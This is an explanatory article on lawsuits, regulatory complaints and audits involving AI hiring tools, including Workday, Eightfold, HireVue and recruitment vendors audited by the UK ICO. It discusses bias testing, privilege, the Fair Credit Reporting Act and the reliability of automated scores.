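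Data from only a few employers may not be enough, because a real effect can be too small to detect at any one of them. Suppose a tool advances 30% of younger applicants and 25% of older ones. At an employer with 100 applicants in each age group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 43% of the time. If the same gap appeared in the combined data from 100 such employers, chance could not plausibly explain it. Workday's platform holds records from all its customers, but each customer can refuse access to its own.

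Beeler did order Workday to hand over reports on its own workforce that it had filed with the EEOC and the federal office that oversees government contractors. Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, so the reports may show whether it knew of possible disparities. But like other workforce data, the reports leave out rejected applicants.

### Whether bias tests should be privileged

The main argument for privilege is that companies would test less without it. A vendor that finds a low impact ratio has created evidence that any rejected applicant could use against it, and it can avoid creating that evidence by not testing. Bussing observes that "the problem with looking is that you may also find problems", but she still recommends testing, with a lawyer's help to protect the results. A vendor that can protect its results has more reason to ask difficult questions, such as whether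 the tool is worse for one group at a particular employer. If it then fixes what it finds, applicants benefit even though they never see the test.

This is a reasonable argument for exploratory tests, but it does not show that vendors need privilege for every test. They have other reasons to look for bias, since customers ask about it, New York City requires audits, and finding a problem early is much cheaper than losing a class action. There seems to be little evidence on how much testing would stop if courts could order companies to disclose the results.

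The case against privilege is stronger when nobody else can run the test. If applicants cannot obtain the employers' records, the vendor's results may be the only direct evidence of how the tool treats different groups. Keeping the results secret then hides that evidence as well as the lawyer's thoughts, and it can leave a biased tool in use because nobody outside the vendor can tell whether the vendor acted on what it found. If sending tests through lawyers keeps the results secret, companies also have a reason to do it for routine quality checks they would have run anyway.

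Employers have a problem with privilege too. CDF Labor Law suggests that they negotiate access to a vendor's bias tests before signing a contract, which makes sense because they can be liable for a discriminatory tool. But Silva Blanco and colleagues read the ruling as suggesting that a company could lose the privilege if it discloses the tests to third parties, so a vendor has a good legal reason to refuse access.

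Laws that require audits can reduce the secrecy. Privilege would not cover an audit summary that an employer has to publish, and the law firm Houston Harbaugh thinks rules such as Local Law 144 make it easier for plaintiffs to argue that a test served an ordinary business purpose. The firm advises clients to keep tests for legal advice separate from tests for regulatory compliance, which would let the public see only the required figures. A better compromise might be for courts to protect lawyers' instructions and interpretations but order disclosure of basic selection rates when plaintiffs cannot get the data any other way.

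Beeler's ruling does not bind other courts, and it depended on how Workday had organised its testing. Favro contrasts it with a copyright case against OpenAI, in which the lawyers' involvement had been incidental or absent and the court refused to protect a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs. A vendor whose engineers run routine bias tests and only copy a lawyer into the emails would probably not get that protection.

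### The dispute over who stays in the case

By late September 2026 the plaintiffs had asked Lin to certify classes, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Dayton's BIN 1340. The proposed classes allege discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny reported that Workday told her the classes would cover millions of people who had applied to hundreds of employers over six years.

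Workday's new arguments rely on gaps in the evidence. It says that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people in the collective, nothing shows that its AI scored them. This may be true, but most of the records that would settle it belong to the employers. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. In 2025 Lin thought that graduation years or work histories could often stand in for age. If Workday is right, the age claim still has no statistical comparison of older and younger applicants.

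The plaintiffs' declarations cover 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. Workday also argues that applicants reported the same result, rejection or silence, from both groups. This weakens any claim that a rejection from a Workday customer is a sign of biased AI, since only about 18% of these employers had one of the features on.

But the comparison cannot show whether the tools treat age groups equally, because it includes only people who say they suffered discrimination. Suppose employers without the tool advance 4% of all applicants, while employers with it advance 4% of younger applicants and 3% of older ones. Employers without the tool would reject 96% of older applicants and employers with it would reject 97%, a difference that no individual could notice. Yet the impact ratio at employers with the tool would be 0.75.

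Workday has also renewed the objections that Lin postponed in 2025. It says that two companies built the three features, trained them on different data and left each customer to configure them. It also argues that recruiters and hiring managers made the decisions, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. These objections are stronger now than at the notice stage because Lin will test the claims against the evidence instead of asking whether they are plausible. If there is enough evidence for each tool, she could separate them, for example by keeping one group for Candidate Skills Match and another for Spotlight.

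Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and she does not appear to have set a trial date. If Workday wins both, the named plaintiffs could pursue their own claims, but everyone else would have to decide whether to sue alone. Few people would pay for a statistical expert and hundreds of subpoenas to challenge their own rejections.

### Suing the employer instead

In *Harper v. Sirius XM*, filed in federal court in Michigan in August 2025, the applicant sued the company that used the screening software. Arshon Harper, a Black information technology worker, says the radio company Sirius XM rejected him for about 150 jobs. He alleges that the company used software from the vendor iCIMS that relied on details such as colleges, past employers and postcodes, which can act as proxies for race. He claims both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, but his claims, like Mobley's, are unproven.

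Harper sued the employer, Sirius XM, so he does not need to prove that it was somebody else's agent. Sirius XM also likely controls its own applicants' records, so it would have a harder time than Workday did arguing that the data belong to someone else. But Harper may need a subpoena to learn how the vendor's model works, and data from one employer may be too limited to reveal a small effect. If he won, a court could order Sirius XM to change how it hires, but the vendor's other customers could keep using the same software.

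## The Eightfold lawsuit: applicants' rights to see and correct their files

In January 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the vendor Eightfold AI in a California state court. They say that Eightfold compiled secret reports on them, and that a 1970 federal law on credit reports entitled them to see those reports and correct any mistakes. They do not claim that the algorithm was biased, as National Law Review points out. Mobley and Harper, by contrast, must show that software treats one group of applicants worse than another, and they need many other people's records to do it. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* suggests that this may be the first time anyone has used the credit-report law against an AI hiring tool.

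### What the two applicants allege

According to Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal through a web address containing "eightfold.ai/careers". Bhaumik, a project manager, applied for a responsible AI job at Microsoft in July 2025 and received an automated rejection two days later. Neither woman got an interview for any job she applied for through Eightfold.

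Some of the data in dispute comes from applicants and employers, and the rest allegedly comes from other sources. According to the complaint, Eightfold's privacy policy mentions professional data from LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow, as well as inferences about a person's "behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". Kistler and Bhaumik also allege "upon information and belief" that Eightfold gathered their social media profiles, location data, and internet and device activity. The legal phrase means that they believe this but cannot yet prove it. They have never seen their files, so they cannot point to a specific error in them.

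The complaint relies on a post by one of Eightfold's engineers to explain the Match Score. First, a language model compares the applicant's record with the job description. It can detect, for example, that a machine learning engineer at a finance start-up and a data scientist at an insurer may have similar abilities. The software then calculates more specific features, such as the overlap in skills and the applicant's resemblance to people who have done the job well. Some of these are predictions, including the applicant's future job titles and how likely she is to join a company like the one hiring. Finally, a model trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs combines the features into a score from 0 to 5.

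Eightfold says it ranks candidates by "likelihood of success". But according to its marketing, the outcomes in its training data include who got interviews, offers or jobs. To the extent that scores are based on those outcomes, a high score means that earlier recruiters chose similar people, whether or not those people were good at the work.

Kistler and Bhaumik say that nobody gave them a separate notice that Eightfold would report on them, asked for their consent to the report, or showed them a copy before rejecting them. They say they also had no way to dispute its contents. Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire* quotes Kistler's complaint to the New York Times about employers: "they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issues".

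Eightfold denies the allegations. It says its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers", and Fisher Phillips reports that the company says it does not scrape social media. These statements do not fully settle where the data comes from, because an applicant who links her LinkedIn profile has arguably shared it intentionally, and a customer could provide data obtained from someone else.

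The case later moved to federal court, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). In April 2026 Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it. No ruling appears to be public, and Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still treated the main question as undecided in October.

### How the Fair Credit Reporting Act works

When Senator William Proxmire introduced the bill that became the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), he described a company with files on the drinking, marriages and morals of 45 million people. Much of the information came from conversations with neighbours. Congress was worried about jobs as well as loans, so the Act has always covered reports that employers use.

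Information about a person is a "consumer report" if it meets three conditions:

- a consumer reporting agency communicates it;
- it bears on the person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living;
- someone uses it, expects to use it or collected it, "in whole or in part", as a factor in deciding whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, employment or certain other things.

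A consumer reporting agency is a firm that, usually for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to supply consumer reports to third parties. The definitions of "consumer reporting agency" and "consumer report" depend on each other, so a court has to consider the firm and its product together.

If both definitions fit, a job application should go like this:

1. The employer tells the applicant, in a document used only for this purpose, that it will obtain a report on her, and she authorises it.
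2. The employer certifies to the agency that it has done so, that it will follow the rules on rejections, and that it will not use the report to discriminate illegally. The agency must not supply a report without this certificate.
3. The agency follows reasonable procedures to make the report as accurate as possible.
4. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, even in part, the employer sends her a copy and a description of her rights.
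5. If she disputes something in the report, the agency investigates and corrects any error.

She can also ask the agency for the information in her file and its sources.

Kistler and Bhaumik sued Eightfold but not PayPal or Microsoft, so their federal claim focuses on the second step. The employer must give notice and send a copy, but the agency must refuse to supply a report until the employer certifies that it will do both. A vendor that never asks for this certification makes it easy for all its customers to skip the other steps.

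The Act provides damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, even if the applicant cannot prove a financial loss. A class of one million applicants could win at least $100 million, though the plaintiffs say only that the class has more than 100 members. They also rely on a similar California law. It guarantees at least $10,000 to a person who sues alone and wins, but that minimum does not apply in class actions such as this one.

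### Whether a match score fits the definitions

The condition about use is the easiest for the applicants to meet. Employers buy the score to help decide whom to interview, and the words "in whole or in part" mean the score need not be the main factor. A score that counted for a third of the decision would probably fall outside New York City's audit law, but it could still be a consumer report.

Eightfold has a better argument about personal characteristics. It describes the Match Score as a comparison between a candidate and a particular job, "not a stand-alone score for a candidate". The same woman could get a 2 for one job and a 4 for another without any change in her character. According to Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026), the applicants answer that the score goes far beyond a résumé and includes inferences about attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes. The applicants seem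 to have the stronger position, because a person's skills and predicted career are personal characteristics in the ordinary sense, even if their value depends on the job.

The hardest question is whether Eightfold assembles or evaluates information to supply reports, or just sells a tool that employers use themselves. In its request for dismissal, Eightfold argues that the Act does not cover software that analyses information consumers provide for employers' internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). If a recruiter used a program on her own computer to sort résumés, few people would call its maker a credit bureau. If "evaluating" covered any program that scores an applicant, the publisher of a typing test might also have to collect certificates and investigate disputes.

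The applicants can reply that Eightfold does much more than supply a sorting program. It allegedly adds outside information to an applicant's profile, keeps her data to assess other people, and scores her with a model trained on data from many employers. A background-check company similarly gathers information from several places, evaluates it and sells the result to employers.

The complaint combines two kinds of outside data that have different legal weight. The billion profiles behind Eightfold's model are mostly information about other people. An old online profile that the software adds to Kistler's file is information about her, and it could be wrong without her knowledge. If the evidence shows that her score used only her résumé and PayPal's job description, her claim will be much weaker. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that applicants who supplied most of the inputs could be considered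 in control of what the algorithm screens. But applicants don't control how a parser reads their résumés.

National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) discusses another possible defence, an exemption for information solely about dealings between the consumer and the firm making the report. The exemption would suit a former employer describing its own experience of a worker, but it seems a poor fit for a score that depends on how other people's careers developed.

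Earlier cases give each side some support. In 2015 a magistrate judge in California dismissed a claim about LinkedIn's reference searches, which showed employers people who might know a candidate. Employers still had to contact those people to learn anything useful, and Mintz (2015) writes that this "extra layer" was enough to protect LinkedIn, although the judge let the plaintiffs amend their claim. A Match Score has no such layer, because it is itself an assessment of the candidate. In 2021 a judge in Minnesota refused to dismiss a job seeker's lawsuit against MyLife.com, which had stated on its page about him that he had arrest or criminal records. That ruling, which Severson describes, helps Kistler and Bhaumik because MyLife, like Eightfold, had denied that it issued consumer reports. But MyLife published supposed facts about a person's past, whereas Eightfold sells employers predictions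 about their applicants.

### The withdrawn federal guidance

In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that enforces the Act, published guidance that supported the applicants on the hardest question. The complaint quotes the bureau's view that a firm could be assembling or evaluating consumer information if it collected the data to train an algorithm that scores workers, or if it based its scores on public data or data from other customers. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in May 2025, according to FindLaw.

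The withdrawal did not change the Act, and a court may still find the guidance's reasoning persuasive. But the withdrawal could reduce the damages. Kistler and Bhaumik cite the guidance as evidence that Eightfold knew it was breaking the law, yet every application they describe in detail came after the withdrawal. Eightfold can argue that its reading of the law was reasonable at the time. If the judge agrees, the violations would not be wilful, and the applicants could lose the $100 to $1,000 payments even if the Act covers match scores.

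They may also have to show that the missing notices harmed them, because federal courts require a concrete injury. That is hard to show if an applicant does not know whether her file contained a mistake. If the federal judge finds no concrete injury, the case would normally go back to state court. Fliegel and Simons (2026), in *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement*, report that California's appeals courts disagree about whether applicants need a concrete injury to sue in state court.

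TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should decide how to regulate these tools, and that courts should not stretch a decades-old law to cover them. The complaint quotes a warning from the 1970 debates about people being reduced to "blips" in "a stolid and unthinking machine". Congress evidently had computers in mind, but it is less clear that it meant to cover companies whose software an employer uses on its own applicants. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law* sides with the applicants, arguing that the Act can apply whether a recruiter or a model makes the decision. This is true if the model uses consumer report data, but the two sides disagree about whether it does.

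### An applicant with a false two-year gap

Suppose a woman worked at a hospital from 2021 to 2023, but the vendor's file leaves out that job and shows a two-year gap. The omission lowers her score from 3.5 to 2.5, and the employer interviews only people who score at least 3. Today she would probably never learn about the error.

If the Act applied, the employer would have to tell her about the report before obtaining it. She could refuse, but the employer might then drop her application. Before rejecting her over the score, the employer would have to send her a copy of the report. If the copy showed her work history, she could spot the missing job and send the vendor proof that she had held it. The vendor would have to investigate and correct the file. She could also ask where the information came from and learn whether a parsing error or an outdated online profile caused the mistake. Correcting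 the file would also help with later applications, because a vendor that keeps it could repeat the error at the next employer.

These rights have limits. The vendor would usually have 30 days to investigate, and the employer would not have to keep the job open. If the copy contained only the number 2.5, she would have to request her file to find the gap. The dispute process also covers only inaccurate or incomplete information. If she had spent those two years caring for a parent, the gap would be accurate, and she could not use the process to argue that the model should ignore it. An inference such as "introvert", a label Akin mentions, would be harder to prove wrong than a gap.

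The duty to send a copy before rejection would also be awkward for employers that rank applicants. An employer that interviews the top 40 of 1,000 applicants may have to send copies to the other 960 before rejecting them. Sending the copies would take little work, since the software already emails rejections. Investigating disputes would take more. If 5% of the 960 objected, the vendor would have 48 files to check for one vacancy. ZwillGen expects a significant compliance burden for both vendors and employers.

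A bias audit would not detect the woman's missing job. Eightfold's model passed every part of its 2026 audit, but the auditor compared groups' scores and did not check whether each applicant's work history was correct. Even many such errors could leave the impact ratio unchanged. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool would select 500 of each if every file were accurate. If false gaps in work histories cause it to reject 10 of those men and 10 of those women, both selection rates fall from 50% to 49% and the impact ratio is still 1.

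If the errors instead keep 10 men and 40 women from being selected, perhaps because the software fails to match records after someone changes their surname, the ratio falls to 0.94 (46% divided by 49%). The tool still easily passes the four-fifths rule, and the audit does not identify any of the 50 people or show that their files were wrong.

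## HireVue video interviews: accuracy and disability

HireVue sells video interviews that its software can transcribe and score. The transcripts can contain errors, and applicants rarely see them. HireVue's New York bias audits gave some identical results for different employers. Since 2019, the company has faced a complaint to a federal regulator, a privacy lawsuit and a disability complaint, and has undergone a voluntary audit. However, the public still does not know how well its scores work for people whose speech is hard for software to transcribe.

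### How facial analysis ended

In November 2019 the privacy group EPIC (2019) accused HireVue of unfair and deceptive practices in a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission. At the time, a candidate's facial movements could affect their score. EPIC said that HireVue falsely denied using facial recognition. HireVue may have been using the term narrowly, since software can analyse expressions without identifying anyone. EPIC also argued that HireVue had not proved its claims to measure qualities such as "emotional intelligence". The commission does not appear to have taken any public action.

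In January 2021 HireVue (2021) announced that it had removed visual analysis from all new assessments in early 2020. It said that language analysis had improved so much that visual data no longer added significant value. EPIC (2021) noted that HireVue had also acknowledged the public outcry. Both reasons are plausible, because a company has little reason to publicly defend a feature that adds little accuracy.

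ORCAA, a consultancy that HireVue had hired, reported in *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) that HireVue removed facial data from existing models only as each came up for its annual review. Some applicants may therefore have received scores based partly on their facial movements well after HireVue stopped building such models.

Applicants in Illinois sued HireVue in January 2022 under a state biometric data law, alleging that it had collected scans of their faces without consent and had no public policy on when it would delete them. HireVue replied that nine of the ten interviews in the complaint had collected no visual data, according to Bloomberg Law's *HireVue Attempts to Escape Biometrics Suit Over AI Interviews* (2022). A judge let most of the claims proceed in February 2024, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Deyerler v. HireVue Expands Biometric Privacy Law to AI Video Interview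 Platform*, and rejected another request for dismissal in late 2025. Two months later the two sides jointly ended the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026). No court had decided whether HireVue broke the law, and a ruling on consent would have revealed little about whether its scores were accurate.

### What the outside audit covered

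ORCAA is led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book on harmful algorithms. In April and May 2020 it examined one use of HireVue's software, a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers, including students. The software scored candidates' recorded answers and games on eight competencies, such as communication and dependability. The employer then invited the highest-ranked candidates to in-person interviews, rejected the lowest-ranked and had someone review the rest.

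HireVue published the report in January 2021, on the day it announced the end of visual analysis. Its press release quoted ORCAA's finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The release also called the audited assessment "a representative use case", but ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging example, which is a sensible way to find problems but a poor basis for claims about other products. The audit also excluded custom assessments, which HireVue builds to predict results such as sales or length of employment at a particular company. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) used the episode to ask whether such audits reduce bias or are just good publicity.

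ORCAA's auditors interviewed HireVue's staff, a customer, a researcher, and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. They then reviewed HireVue's documents and agreed on a list of improvements with the company. They relied on HireVue's account of its progress on those improvements. They also accepted the company's assurances about data security, including its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications, because cybersecurity was outside ORCAA's expertise.

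HireVue already tested for gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and age, and its policy was to withhold any assessment with a gap that was both large and statistically significant. But it considered disability only "when possible", because employers often don't collect the data. It had compared native and non-native English speakers, but had not yet looked at regional accents.

HireVue also removed variables closely correlated with race, sex or age, but only if they were "not very predictive" of the outcome. In the audited assessment, the interview models predicted the scores that trained human reviewers would have given. If those reviewers shared a prejudice, a variable that reflected it would help predict their scores and could stay in the model.

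HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score, for example because the candidate was inaudible or had said very little. An analysis prompted by ORCAA's audit found that this happened at different rates across ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue decided to let the software score short answers, after checking that its training data contained enough of them. This closed the gap between groups in how often a person scored their videos, but ORCAA does not report what scores the candidates then received, so the change may not have helped them.

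### Whether the scores mean anything

*An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) defines reliability as the consistency of a test's measurements and validity as the extent to which it measures what it is supposed to. A test must be reliable to be valid, but reliability is not enough, since a scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is consistent but wrong. A hiring test also needs to predict how well people will do the job.

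ORCAA considered validity only as it related to fairness, and checked the scores against human ratings and the results of psychometric tests, not against job performance. The best public evidence on performance comes mostly from HireVue's own staff. Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, in *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, trained models on real applicants' interviews and report these average correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

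| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Software's score and trained human raters' score | 0.66 |
| Same person's scores on two occasions | 0.72 |
| Scores for different competencies | 0.58 |
| Software's score and job performance, at five organisations | 0.24 |

A correlation of 0.24 is useful to an employer but weak evidence about any one applicant. If scores and performance are both normally distributed, about 58% of people who score in the top half on the interview would also be in the top half for performance, compared with 50% if the employer chose at random. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because the researchers did not adjust the figure for problems such as missing data on rejected applicants.

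Liff and colleagues call the result for repeated interviews, 0.72, good. But Rhea and colleagues cite a minimum of 0.90 for tests used to make decisions about individuals, with 0.95 as the desirable standard. At 0.72, about 24% of the people who scored in the top half the first time would fall into the bottom half the second time, compared with 14% at 0.90. Some of this change occurs because applicants give better answers on some days than others, which would also affect human interviewers' ratings.

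The correlation of 0.58 between different competencies is also rather high. It may mean that people who are strong in one competency tend to be strong in others, or that the software partly measures something general, such as how fluently a person answers. Newer software may share this problem. In *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments*, a language model scored 117 people's written answers for four competencies, and those scores were also substantially correlated with each other.

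None of these figures appears in a New York bias audit, so a tool that picked applicants at random, with no reliability or validity, could do well in one. A tool can also select two groups at equal rates while working for only one of them. Suppose the software transcribes most applicants well but garbles every answer from people with a certain accent, so that their scores are random but have the same average and spread as everyone else's. Both groups would pass at the same rate, for an impact ratio of 1, but the best candidates with that accent would have no better chance than the worst.

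### A deaf employee's interview at Intuit

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other lawyers filed a complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC against HireVue and the financial software company Intuit. Their client, D.K., is a deaf Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), she had worked for Intuit in every tax season since late 2019, earned a bonus each year and helped lead a team of about 400 people. In 2024 her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion to seasonal manager.

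Intuit required a HireVue interview. D.K. had already warned the head of Intuit's accessibility team that the platform might exclude disabled applicants. She asked for captions typed by a person. Intuit replied that she could turn on subtitles in HireVue's software, but she found no such option when she started the interview. She had to rely on her web browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes when the recorded interviewer used complicated words.

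D.K. received an automated rejection in August. In September she received an email advising her to give "more concise and direct answers" and to "practice active listening".

The complaint's two main arguments are that Intuit and HireVue failed to give D.K. an interview she could follow, and that HireVue's AI probably misheard her and marked her down. HireVue's chief executive denied the factual basis of the second argument, telling HR Dive that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit called the allegations "entirely without merit" and said it makes reasonable accommodations for all candidates.

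The ACLU has little evidence that AI scored this interview. HireVue's platform can score answers automatically, according to the complaint, and D.K. inferred from the email's return address and generic wording that automated analysis had produced the feedback. If HireVue is right, the argument about AI scoring fails, but the argument about captions does not depend on who or what scored her answers. A human reviewer could also have penalised her for how she communicates. The companies' records should show whether AI scoring was on, but D.K. says that five months after she asked for her personnel file, Intuit had given her only minimal documents from it.

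Neither agency appears to have announced a decision. The EEOC closed disparate impact charges in 2025, but that alone should not have ended this one, because the complaint also alleges a failure to accommodate her disability.

The problem with accommodations had come up before. ORCAA had listed a planned change to HireVue's instructions that would explicitly encourage candidates to discuss their options with the employer's diversity team before starting. Intuit's email inviting D.K. to the interview did not mention accommodations and gave only an address for technical support. HireVue may have added the advice inside its platform, but candidates would have seen it there only after opening the interview.

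### Speech recognition and accents

Even if AI played no part in D.K.'s rejection, the complaint raises a question about the accuracy of software that scores transcripts. A different system at Intuit, which checked how closely staff followed a script on the phone, had already misrecognized D.K.'s speech and recorded departures from the script that she had not made. She says Intuit responded by moving her from phone calls to text chat. The ACLU also cites a study by Zhao and colleagues in which several speech-recognition systems performed ten times worse on deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, getting half their words wrong on average.

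The end of facial analysis may have made transcription errors more important. Liff and colleagues used only text in their models, partly because earlier research had found larger differences between groups when models included nonverbal behaviour. This was a reasonable choice, but it makes the score depend entirely on the transcript. If the software gets 60 words wrong in a 120-word answer, the model cannot use facial expression or tone of voice to compensate.

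A bias audit under New York's law would not find the problem, because the law does not cover disability. Extending the law to disability would help only a little, because few applicants are deaf and many of them would not disclose it. When HireVue tests for bias, it considers a sample robust if it has at least 50 people in each group. If one applicant in 500 were deaf, HireVue would need data on about 25,000 applicants, and would need to know which of them were deaf.

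A vendor could run an easier, more direct test by paying deaf volunteers to record answers, having a person correct the transcripts, and scoring both versions. Any change in the score would come from transcription errors. Real applicants would not have to disclose anything, and a few dozen volunteers could be enough to reveal a large effect.

Even when transcripts are correct, a model might score candidates differently because of how they phrase things. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) describes an experiment by Rao and colleagues in which the language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored interview transcripts from India and the United Kingdom. The two countries' scores still differed after the researchers swapped details such as gender, caste and region. Rao and colleagues attributed the gap to linguistic features.

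In October 2026 the ACLU (2026) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, a vendor whose Emotify test has applicants match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU says Emotify closely resembles clinical tests for autism. US disability law generally prohibits medical examinations before a job offer, so this argument could succeed without statistics on autistic applicants' scores. The complaint also raises concerns about Criteria's AI video interviews, including that they perform worse for people with accents.

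### What outsiders found by taking the tests

Around 2021 the journalist Hilke Schellmann tested the accuracy of an automated phone interview from another vendor, Curious Thing. Answering in English, she scored 8.5 out of 9 for English competency. She then answered every question by reading aloud in German and scored 6. She repeated the German interview and scored 6 again, so the score was consistent even though it could not have measured her English.

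Schellmann also worked with Rhea and other researchers on a larger test in 2020 and 2021. The team paid about $3,000 for subscriptions to Humantic AI and Crystal, two tools that claimed to infer personality from a résumé or online profile. The researchers changed one thing at a time, such as the file format, and compared the scores.

Crystal gave the same scores when the team submitted the same text a month later. But its "dominance" scores for PDF and plain-text versions of the same résumés had a correlation of only 0.82. Changing the format also roughly doubled some people's "steadiness" scores and halved others'. Crystal's scores from a person's résumé and LinkedIn profile agreed even less, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.53. Humantic AI's scores changed substantially when a résumé included a link to the applicant's LinkedIn profile. For "extraversion", the correlation between scores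 with and without the link was 0.08.

Crystal's median scores barely changed because the increases and decreases cancelled out, so an audit that compared only group averages could have missed the problem. Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither tool was valid for high-stakes decisions. The products may have changed since then, but the audit method still works and does not need the vendor's cooperation. Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate, but the researchers declined because they wanted to stay independent.

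A more recent test, Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, found similar problems in software that uses language models. The advocacy group gave the same scripted answers in 16 AI video interviews on the recruitment platform Talenteria in early 2026. Scores for a legal officer job ranged from 4.9 to 6.0, so an employer with a cut-off of 5.5 would have accepted some interviews and rejected others.

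Small differences in delivery could explain part of the range, and the AI interviewer sometimes repeated a question. But when the group submitted identical CVs for identical legal officer jobs, the scores still ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. Talenteria replied that it had since updated its models and scoring.

Language models can be more consistent than this. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models each scored 996 short written answers three times. The reliability of a single run was between 0.94 and 0.98, above the 0.90 minimum. The answers were not from job interviews, and each answer's text was identical in all three runs, which is an easier test than scoring an applicant who makes the same point in different words.

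In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) tested an AI system on invented interview answers, each written in three ways. The most cautious version decided only if it found supporting quotations in the answer and all three wordings led to the same result. Otherwise it deferred. In the final test of 216 answers, it decided 184 and disagreed with the reference judgements on seven of them. The requirement that all three results match blocked 11 decisions, ten of which would have agreed with the reference judgements. AI had helped produce those judgements, so the test cannot show how often the system was right.

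Alsayed also separates evidence that a candidate lacks a skill from an absence of evidence either way. A badly garbled transcript is an absence of evidence, and a very short answer may be too. Sending those interviews to a person would take an employer some time. In Alsayed's test, the matching requirement would have given a recruiter 11 more of the 216 answers to read.

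## The UK data regulator's audits of recruitment software

ORCAA's audit of HireVue covered one product, and HireVue had commissioned it. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, which now calls itself the Information Commission's Office), got similar access to several vendors of recruitment software. Its report, *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), describes serious problems that no New York bias audit would have revealed. However, every vendor had agreed to take part, and the ICO named none of them.

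### How the audits worked

The audits covered sourcing tools, which search a database for people who might suit a vacancy, and tools that score CVs, written applications, games and interview answers. The ICO left out generative AI and software that processes biometric data, such as emotion detection in video interviews. The findings may therefore not apply to the language models that vendors such as Talenteria now use.

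At each vendor, the auditors looked at the same ten areas, including security, accuracy, contracts and what the vendor told applicants. They read policies, design documents and system specifications, and interviewed privacy and technical staff. The ICO does not list running the tools among the auditors' methods.

The ICO gave each vendor its own report. The public report combines the findings but leaves out how many vendors there were, how the ICO chose them and how many refused to take part. Vendors that expected bad results had a reason to refuse, so the ones that took part were probably better than average.

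The auditors made 296 recommendations. Vendors accepted 97% of them and partially accepted the other 3%, or about nine. The report's executive summary simplifies this by describing them all as accepted. The public cannot tell which recommendations were only partially accepted or what the vendors declined to do.

### Filters, copied profiles and indefinite storage

Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. One vendor guessed people's gender and ethnicity from their names and other profile details, then let recruiters use the guesses to include or exclude whole groups in searches, rather than using them to check for bias. Vendors may build such filters because some sourcing tools are meant to help employers find more diverse candidates, but a recruiter could use the same filter to hide women from the results.

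An impact ratio could easily miss such a filter. Suppose a recruiter hides all the women in the database and invites only men to apply. Fifty men apply, along with five women who saw the job advertised elsewhere, and the employer advances ten of the men and one of the women. Both selection rates are 20%, so the ratio is 1. The hidden women never applied, so they are not in the data, but an auditor can find the filter by reading the product's specification.

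Vendors with large databases had typically copied profiles in bulk from job networking sites and social media, or bought them from data brokers. The people in the databases rarely knew. One vendor had everyone's name and email address but contacted nobody. It relied on an exemption for cases where informing people would take disproportionate effort, but could not explain why emailing them would be so difficult.

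Several of these vendors planned to keep the profiles indefinitely. Another said in its privacy policy that it would keep them for one year, but it restarted the year whenever it added new information to a profile, so in practice it kept most of its database permanently. This could be discovered only by comparing the policy with what the vendor did, as the auditors had to do.

The ICO's auditors followed applicants' data through the company and asked what each use was for. They could therefore investigate where the vendor got the data, whether applicants knew, what else the vendor used the data for and when it would delete them. The spreadsheet used to calculate an impact ratio does not record this information.

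### Why guessed ethnicity can hide bias

Other vendors monitored bias using guesses about candidates' gender and ethnicity. The ICO concluded that the guesses were not accurate enough for this, and the vendors generally could not show otherwise.

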